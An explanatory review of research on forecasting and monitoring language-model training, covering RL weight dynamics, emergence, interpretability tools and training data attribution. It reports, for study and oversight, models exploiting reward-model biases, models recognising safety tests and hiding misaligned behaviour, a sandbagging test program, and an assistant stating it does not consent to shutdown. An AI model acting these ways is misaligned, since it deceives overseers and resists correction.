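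Zhang and colleagues also compressed measurements of performance, gradients and the optimiser into a short list of numbers, which they call a meta-state. In runs that collapsed, the meta-state drifted away from its normal range before performance fell. They found this by looking back at runs they knew had failed. To use this drift as an alarm during training, a developer would also need to know how often healthy runs drift in the same way. The researchers do not present their work as a method of control, but a reliable alarm could trigger a return to a checkpoint before much compute is lost.

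### One direction in each weight matrix

Some researchers try to predict the parameters themselves. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, compared language models before and after RL on problems with checkable answers. For each weight matrix they subtracted the old values from the new ones, which gives the update ΔW. They then split it by singular value decomposition:

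ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to the layer's output, with strength σ. The researchers kept only the first term, which is the strongest, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the original matrix. In a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, this replaces 4.2 million separate changes with two lists of 2,048 numbers and a strength.

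Across 13 models and 10 algorithms, the reduced models kept an average of 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. Cai and colleagues describe this as more than 99% of the gains from RL, but their relative accuracy is a ratio of total scores, which gives a higher figure than the share of the gains kept. If RL raised a model's score from 40 to 50 and the reduced model scored 49.5, the ratio would be 99%, but the reduced model would have kept 95% of the gain. The finding is still striking. It did not hold for supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs), which both needed many more terms.

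Cai and colleagues also report that the main direction moves almost linearly during training. Their fits had an average R² of 0.914 (1 is a perfect fit). Forecasts are a better test, because a high R² is easy to obtain when each checkpoint contains far more numbers than there are checkpoints. From the first 40% of one run, they extrapolated a model that averaged 53.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for the complete run and 46.3 for the model at the 40% mark. Extrapolating from the first 10% gave only 46.5.

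*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) found similar behaviour in 13 settings. Most weights, and the log-probabilities of most tokens, followed nearly straight lines over training, with an R² above 0.7. In supervised fine-tuning, the R² values for weights centred on about 0.4. The researchers attribute the difference to the noisy reward in RL, which gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame. Rare patterns tend to cancel out over many updates, while frequent ones accumulate in a steady direction. The lines stayed nearly straight when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold or replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent.

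A line that fits past checkpoints well can still predict later ones badly. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) fitted lines to the main direction of the parameter updates over the first ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. The predictions were poor for more than half of the updates. A nonlinear predictor worked better and reduced the compute needed for training by about 37.5%.

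The main direction also leaves out effects that matter for control. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping only that direction lowered most scores for knowledge, safety and following instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 77.4 to 73.2 on a safety test, and a 32-billion-parameter one dropped from 53.4 to 46.7 on following instructions. A developer who used this shortcut to predict a finished model could therefore misjudge its safety, even after predicting its mathematics scores almost correctly.

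### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

The loss is an average over a vast number of tokens, and a particular ability may affect very few of them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists many tasks on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. It calls an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

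Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 60%. The score appears to jump even though the model is improving smoothly. The paper also found that over 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

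The metric argument explains many jumps, but probably not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models performed no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother metrics. The argument also leaves a practical problem, because someone who wants a working program or a correct proof needs the whole answer to be right. A smoother metric helps a developer only if she can find one in advance and knows how it relates to success on the full task.

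OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its pass rate on a set of coding problems. On another task, performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues developed a more general method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They found that fine-tuning models on a task made the jump in performance appear at a smaller scale, and that more fine-tuning data shifted it further. They described this shift with an "emergence law", which they extrapolated back to models with no fine-tuning. In some cases, the law predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more compute. This gives useful warning, but compute can increase by much more than that between generations of models. Other researchers look for earlier signs inside the network.

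Chance adds further uncertainty. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds for each size, making 50 runs including the original models. Most runs of the same size developed very similarly, but a few were outliers. This consistency is reassuring for anyone who forecasts from a single run, but the study covered only small models and a limited set of properties. The two-parameter example showed that a seed can determine behaviour that no test examines.

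Even a well-predicted score can hide different kinds of learning. In the chess experiments, on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it made some very unlikely correct moves more likely, but it also strengthened wrong ones. The share of puzzles solved on the first attempt rose steadily, while for larger models the share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed.

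### Perplexity as a yardstick of capability

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) nevertheless proposes that developers should compare how capable their models are by perplexity, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

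According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's log-perplexity figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the test set is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the recent rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months.

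*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Perplexity has advantages as a measure for such limits because it changes smoothly and developers already know how to forecast it. They could therefore predict, before starting a run, when it would reach a limit.

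However, a company could evade such a limit, for example by excluding the kind of text used in the test from pretraining. It could then report a higher perplexity than its model's other abilities would suggest.

A common objection, supported by good evidence, is that a limit on perplexity would leave developers free to improve their models by other means, mainly in post-training. In Shen and colleagues' law, a model with a fixed pretraining loss keeps improving as RL compute grows. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning step by step before answering can greatly improve a model's answers without lowering its perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect from models whose parameters are public. Scores on an index combining many benchmarks rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did among the best of these models (95% confidence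 interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most.

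## Reading what a model is learning while it trains

A falling loss gives developers little idea of which abilities a model is acquiring. To find out, researchers measure the model's outputs on chosen inputs, or its parameters or activations, at successive checkpoints. They hope to detect an ability or a trait before it affects behaviour.

### A score for one ability

Language models can use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part, an ability called in-context learning. The overall loss is a poor measure of it, because grammar and general knowledge affect the loss much more. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic isolated the ability with a subtraction in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022):

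score = (average loss at token 500) − (average loss at token 50)

Suppose one checkpoint has losses of 2.9 at token 50 and 2.8 at token 500, and a later one has 2.6 and 2.2. The score, which is the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, goes from −0.1 to −0.4. The model has improved at both positions, but the subtraction removes most of the improvement unrelated to the longer context. Barez and colleagues recount that the score changed sharply within a narrow window of training, while the overall loss curve had only a small bump.

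A score like this detects only the ability its designers had in mind. A method called POLCA instead groups examples whose losses follow similar paths during a run. Some groups correspond to concepts that the model learned abruptly, even though the overall loss showed no abrupt change. Someone still has to work out what the examples in a group have in common.

### How induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues traced the sudden change to the model's attention layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own parameters that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences, so after A B C A B, it makes C more likely.

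This normally takes two layers. In the first, a head copies the identity of each token to the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. In a later layer, the induction head matches the current token, B, against that record and copies C into the prediction. At early checkpoints, the models relied on token frequencies, and the first A B did not improve their predictions. Induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same window in which the score changed.

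To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form more easily. The timing alone does not prove causation, and disabling the heads in the finished model would show only that it depends on them after training. A head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. In the "smeared key" version, each key is a mixture of the keys for that token and the token before it, in proportions the model learns. The key at C therefore already contains information about B, so one layer can implement the whole mechanism. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the transition came earlier.

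This is unusually good evidence of causation because the researchers changed how a mechanism forms and the ability changed with it. The evidence is strongest for small models made only of attention layers. For larger models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations.

Barez and colleagues describe later controlled experiments in which many heads became induction-like gradually, and the sharp change came from their combined effect. Induction heads can also turn into another kind of head, which becomes mainly responsible for learning from a few examples in the prompt. A developer who monitored only induction heads could therefore see them fade while the model kept this ability.

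### Progress measures and sudden generalisation

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but begins to generalise only after much more training. Power, Burda and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks that learned arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues then worked out what one such network was doing, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network added numbers modulo 113, which means it gave the remainder after dividing their sum by 113.

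The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. In simplified form, its score for c as the answer to a + b was

s(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k runs over a few frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. One frequency barely separates that answer from its neighbours (with k = 1, the next number scores 0.998), but different frequencies fall away at different rates, so their sum has one clear peak.

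A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. Nanda, Chan and colleagues built one by removing everything from the network's output except the frequencies it used and computing the loss on what remained. This loss began to fall while accuracy on new sums was still flat. A second measure, the loss on the training sums with only those frequencies removed, rose during the same period because the network increasingly depended on the new mechanism. Accuracy on new sums jumped later, as the network completed the mechanism and lost its memorised answers.

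One explanation is that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, gradually shifts the network from memorisation to the general method, which needs smaller parameters to produce equally confident answers. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) used this explanation to predict that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if trained further on few enough examples, and their experiments confirmed the prediction.

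Successful predictions like this are rare, and this one concerned a toy network. Unlike language model pretraining, grokking experiments use small datasets and many passes over the same examples, and their weight decay differs. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over. Nanda, Chan and colleagues could define their progress measures only after they had understood the finished network, which is a practical drawback of such measures.

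### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) requires no prior knowledge of the mechanism. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different parameter settings produce the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near the trained setting θ\* whose loss is within ε of L(θ\*). For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (Some models need an extra logarithmic factor.) With one parameter and the loss θ², the settings within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε. The volume is therefore 2ε^(1/2), and λ is 1/2. The loss θ⁴ is flatter near its minimum and gives λ = 1/4.

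The two-parameter model trained only on the input (1, 0) also has λ = 1/2, because w₂ has no effect on its loss. Adding examples with the input (0, 1) raises λ to 1. In simple cases like this, λ is half the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine.

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a large model, so Lau, Furman and colleagues estimate λ by sampling, in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025). Starting from θ\*, a program takes many small steps. Each combines a move down the gradient, some random noise and a pull back towards θ\*. The estimate is

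λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − L(θ\*)), with β = 1/ln n

where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. If most nearby settings are almost as good as θ\*, the noise hardly raises the loss and the estimate is small. For the losses θ² and θ⁴, the average rise is 1/(2nβ) and 1/(4nβ), so the formula returns the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

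In small transformers, the estimated LLC changed as known structures formed during training. George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated it for single attention heads in a two-layer model. Heads with similar roles had similar curves, and by comparing the curves the researchers found a previously undocumented circuit for common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. They did not have to specify in advance what kinds of head to look for. But the estimates take a lot of computation, and this per-head version has worked only on toy models. A rising LLC also doesn't show what the model has learned. Susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a small change in the data, use similar sampling.

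### Warnings found after the event

Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that nearly all evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers study a mechanism after it has formed, find something that preceded it, and trace that back through saved checkpoints. Nobody had yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred. Working backwards makes it easy to pick a signal that happened to come first and to overlook healthy runs where the same signal appeared and nothing followed.

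Internal changes sometimes precede changes in a model's behavior. For example, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's recall improved. In models trained to fill in missing words, attention heads that follow sentence structure appeared before scores on a grammar test rose, and suppressing those heads delayed the rise. To use such changes to make forecasts, researchers would have to specify the signal, the threshold and the expected outcome before the training run.

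The closest attempts mostly use outputs rather than internal mechanisms. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used small models and early checkpoints to forecast which training sequences a larger model would memorise. Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted reward hacking from signals including the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of the trained model's answers. Their predictor ranked a case that led to reward hacking above one that did not about 82% of the time. Internal signals have also had some success for fine-tuning, notably persona vectors, which are directions in activation space associated with traits.

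Barez and colleagues outline how a developer could act on a reliable signal. She would decide in advance what range is acceptable and measure the signal at each checkpoint. If the signal left that range, she would change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint, then check that the unwanted ability did not come back. No published system does all of this at scale.

### Comparing checkpoints with sparse autoencoders

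Model diffing means finding which internal features or circuits differ between two models, such as two checkpoints of one run. Subtracting their parameters shows how much the models differ but not what the difference means, so researchers first need meaningful units to compare. Single neurons seemed unsuitable because many respond to apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their representations.

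A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to separate the overlapping concepts. It converts an activation list h into a much longer list f of features, then tries to rebuild h:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The sparse autoencoder's loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + μΣfᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations ĥ, and the second, with weight μ, keeps most features fᵢ at zero. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

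An SAE trained at one checkpoint works less well at another, because the directions that represent concepts change during training. One remedy is to initialize each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE. Another is to use a crosscoder, which maps the activations of both checkpoints into one shared set of features. Studies using these methods have found that features for particular tokens form first and abstract ones later. A feature's direction keeps drifting for a while after its meaning is established, then settles.

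That drift can mislead, because a crosscoder may classify a feature as new when training has only rotated an old one. Even a genuinely new feature may have no effect on the model's answers. SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained, and a second SAE trained from another seed can find different features. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating a supposedly new feature as a hypothesis. A simpler method sometimes works as well. When a language model summarised the differences between two models' answers, it matched an SAE method on many dimensions and found more abstract differences in behaviour.

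### Putting activations into words

At each layer, a transformer updates each token's residual stream, which is a list of activations. After the last layer, a matrix W_U converts that list into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies W_U to the activations from an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. This often fails because earlier layers represent information differently.

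The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026. For a given layer ℓ, it uses

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t)

where h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final(t′) is the final one at the same or a later token. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects what the model is about to say, now or later. Anthropic averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts, to separate a general disposition to say a word from the use of a concept in one context. The readout is

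softmax(W_U · norm(J·h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns them into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, it output an ordinary count, but the readout included "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness". Anthropic also compared a model's readouts before and after post-training. After post-training, reactions such as safety concerns appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. For a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, the readout included "reward" and "bias". The lens can therefore show some of what a stage of training has changed, including things that do not appear in the model's output.

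It covers only part of the computation. Each reading is a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens may show up as an ambiguous fragment, a problem that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers the readings are mostly noise, and in the last few they mainly show the next word. A mathematical analysis by Yan, Ding and colleagues, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), found that the readings mostly concern a few concepts the model may express soon, so a plan for much later in the text might barely appear in them.

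Some of the noise is avoidable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations, computed a separate Jacobian for each group and learned a weight for each. In practice, the weighting discarded the worst groups. Their version found intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported the finding.

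The training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful description, so a plausible description may still be wrong. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an online essay, objects that users cannot trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and that the describing model can invent thoughts. Research on related tools supports this worry, since some of them reconstruct the original prompt and guess an explanation from it. It is therefore essential to check the descriptions with other methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

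### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

Researchers disagree about what these tools are for. The most ambitious aim is to "read a neural network the way we read a computer program" (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). A developer who could do that would not need to guess in advance which traits to test for.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up this aim as its main goal over the previous year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a concrete safety problem and measuring progress on a "proxy task", a test on which success would be real evidence of progress. Its leading example comes from Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on tests of misaligned behaviour, partly because it recognised the tests. Researchers discovered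 this without a full account of the model. They subtracted a steering vector for that recognition from its activations, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The DeepMind team also criticised its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could rebuild activations, without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful. The team had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this prediction largely failed when tested. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody expected. Anthropic researchers continue to develop them, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a new variant in *Circuits Updates*.

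One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding a path to impact steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised Nanda's view as "probably dead" for the most ambitious vision. The team itself was milder, saying it cannot rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment.

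Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their outputs. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents in which its models misbehaved. Its production monitors already use the output of tools that translate activations into text. A drawback for anyone trying to control training is that proxy tasks direct attention to problems people already know about, while a full account of a model might reveal others.

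### Whether single neurons are already legible

Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that the field abandoned the ambitious aim too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the evidence for superposition that helped turn the field away from neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, were easy to interpret. After Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the model's size and data the same, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

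Cammarata also followed neurons through training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its triggers were unrelated, but its training history shows how they are connected. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function when Cammarata counted their positive and negative activations separately. That figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single function.

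Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran stricter tests on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with random text as the comparison. That comparison is fairly easy, since a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, seldom fires on random text. The 2.9% rise in loss also matters, because by the exponent relating loss to compute that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found, it would correspond to training with little more than half the compute. A rare but dangerous behaviour could also depend on activations that hardly affect the average loss.

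*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides some independent support. It examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two things that look unrelated, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" for both. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these outputs with the J-lens, so their results would miss anything the J-lens misses.

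Their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The study also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped auditors find hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning largely reused functions neurons had learned in pretraining. This form of model diffing doesn't require training an SAE, and it would take little enough compute to repeat at many checkpoints.

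Even if every neuron were readable, the whole network might not be. Turner and colleagues explain that even perfectly readable units must pass information through a residual stream with limited room, so large weights can connect units that never interact on real text. Someone who reads those weights as a program would find connections that do nothing useful. Cammarata, and Shone and Dunlap, mostly address what individual neurons mean and say less about this problem.

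### Transluce's plan to learn from experiments

The research organisation Transluce proposes training a model to predict another model's behaviour. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes an "oversight model" that would learn from a huge collection of experiments on one "subject model". Each experiment is a short Python program that changes something, such as the prompt, activations or weights, and measures the effect.

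One example program tests for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on a test. It generates 20 tasks of a given kind and runs the subject model on them with and without a label identifying them as a safety evaluation. A judge model grades the answers from 0 to 10, and the program records whether the label lowered the average by more than 1.5 points. After training on many such programs and their outputs, the oversight model could work backwards from a positive result and propose kinds of task on which sandbagging is likely. A person could then run the program to check these proposals.

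Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running a program always gives its true output, but that output may not answer the question the program was written to answer. In the sandbagging example, the judge may grade badly, or the label may change the answers for a reason other than sandbagging. The plan also depends on the hypothesis that people can express any well-defined question about a model as such a program, which Transluce has illustrated with examples but not proved.

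Transluce plans to test the idea in stages, starting small. To use it during training, developers would have to keep the oversight model up to date, because each update to the subject model could make some of the recorded experiments obsolete.

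## Tracing a behaviour back to the training data

A developer who finds an unwanted trait in a checkpoint still has to work out where it came from. Training data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. To do this, the developer estimates how the model would behave if those examples had been left out.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express a model's behaviour as a function of its training data:

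f(w) = φ(A(w))

The list w has one weight for each training example, where 1 keeps the example and 0 removes it. A is the whole training procedure, which turns the weighted data into parameters, and φ is a measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on one answer. The effect of leaving out a set of examples S is

Δ(S) = f(**1** − **1**_S) − f(**1**)

where **1** is a list of ones, and **1**_S has ones for the examples in S and zeros elsewhere.

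Retraining without S measures this effect directly. But two runs can also differ because of their seeds, so a researcher has to either keep the seed and data order the same or average over many seeds. Keeping them the same shows how this particular model would have changed, while averaging shows what the training procedure tends to produce.

Measuring the effects of training examples by retraining takes many runs. To measure the average effects of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, an early language model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs, with one full run and 50 reduced runs for each of 50 seeds. Testing each of Instella-MoE's 2.9 million fine-tuning conversations once would take 2.9 million extra fine-tuning runs. Most attribution methods therefore estimate the effects without retraining.

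### The effect of a single update

The simplest estimate comes from the update rule. One gradient step on a training example z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z). If the step is small, the change in the loss on a test case q is approximately the gradient of that loss multiplied by the change in the parameters:

L(q, θ(t+1)) − L(q, θ(t)) ≈ ∇L(q) · (θ(t+1) − θ(t)) = −η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

If the training and test gradients are (1, 2) and (3, −1), their dot product is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. With η = 0.01, the step lowers the test loss by about 0.01, because the change in the first parameter lowers it by 0.03 and the change in the second raises it by 0.02. A training example helps with a test case when their gradients point in broadly the same direction.

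TracIn, a method from 2020, sums these dot products over several saved checkpoints, each multiplied by the learning rate at that checkpoint. It does not account for how an early update changes all the later ones. It also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas AdamW rescales the step for each parameter.

### Influence functions and curvature

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate where training would end up after a small change in the data. Suppose training has reached a minimum, where the gradient of the average loss is zero, and a developer gives example z a small extra weight ε. The parameters shift by some amount δ until the total gradient is zero again:

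Hδ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, so δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how quickly each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. The test loss changes by about

−ε ∇L(q) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Including the curvature can reverse the sign of the estimated change in test loss. For the same two gradients, the estimate without the curvature matrix is −ε. If H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, the rest of the data hold the first parameter in place ten times as firmly as the second. The estimate is then −ε(3/10 − 2), or +1.7ε, so extra weight on z raises the loss.

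For a model with 16 billion parameters, H would have about 2.6 × 10²⁰ entries. It may also have no inverse, and training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum. Barez and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to replace H with the related Gauss–Newton matrix and add a small positive number to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. The formula then estimates something slightly different, namely how the parameters would shift if z gained weight while the model stayed close to its current parameters and predictions.

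K-FAC approximates the matrix by treating each layer separately and building its curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its gradients. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, it stores 8.4 million numbers instead of 17.6 trillion. EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's estimate of how strong the curvature is in each direction. TrackStar instead compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from them.

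*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of the answers the team traced was an AI assistant's statement that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared phrases with that answer, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The result is suggestive, but the team searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and did not retrain the model without the scene. They also found that influence was usually spread over many texts.

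### Learning from many runs, or from every step of one

Datamodels estimate influence by retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts a model's result on one test case based on which examples its subset included. Each example's coefficient is its estimated influence. *TRAK* (2023) reduces the number of training runs by approximating each trained model as linear near its final parameters. It compresses the gradients with random projections and averages the estimates over a few models.

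MAGIC instead computes the exact derivative of f with respect to every example's weight. It goes backwards through the training run, one update at a time, and tracks how each example's contribution affected the rest of training. It then predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their derivatives. The prediction is approximate because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in weight, and removing an example is a large change.

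### Matching text

*OLMoTrace* searches a model's training data for text that matches its response, but does not estimate how much that text influenced the response. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the open OLMo models, whose complete training data are public. It finds the longest passages in a response that appear word for word in the data, keeps those that are long or contain rare words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. The search is fast because the team sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that begins there, so the program can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

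The developers warn that a match does not mean the document caused the response. A small change in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in pieces of code and found that OLMoTrace became ineffective on passages longer than 15 tokens.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
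| Retraining | Training data and a set to remove | The actual change in behaviour | One run per set and seed |
| Datamodels | Models trained on random subsets | A coefficient for each example | Many training runs |
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints, training data, a test case | A score for each example | One gradient per example per checkpoint |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | One trained model, training data, a test case | A score for each example | The curvature estimate, then one gradient per example |
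| TRAK | A few trained models, training data, a test case | A score for each example | One gradient per example per model |
| MAGIC | A full record of the training run, a test case | A derivative for each example | 3 to 5 times the cost of training, for each test case |
| OLMoTrace | A response and an index of the training data | Matching passages and documents | About 4.5 seconds per response, with 40 terabytes of fast storage |

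### Checking the estimates by retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the model, and compare the losses with the method's predictions. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the actual one.

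*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods against 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. SOURCE approximates the path of training from a few checkpoints. Ilyas and Engstrom had reported 0.97 for MAGIC on Gemma 2B after removing 1% of its fine-tuning data, while the methods they compared it with did no better than guessing.

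MAGIC's scores are impressive, but they come from fine-tuning and small training runs, and the retrained models used the same seed and data order as the original. MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass for each test case, which is a serious limitation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of passes by running them on combinations of test cases. With 100 passes for 500 test cases, this method scored 0.55 on a language model with 92 million parameters, while MAGIC scored 0.995 with all 500 passes.

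Quirke and colleagues also applied MAGIC to a larger, 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on text related to biological hazards. They removed the 10% of tokens that contributed most to its performance on a biosecurity test and retrained the model. The test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens.

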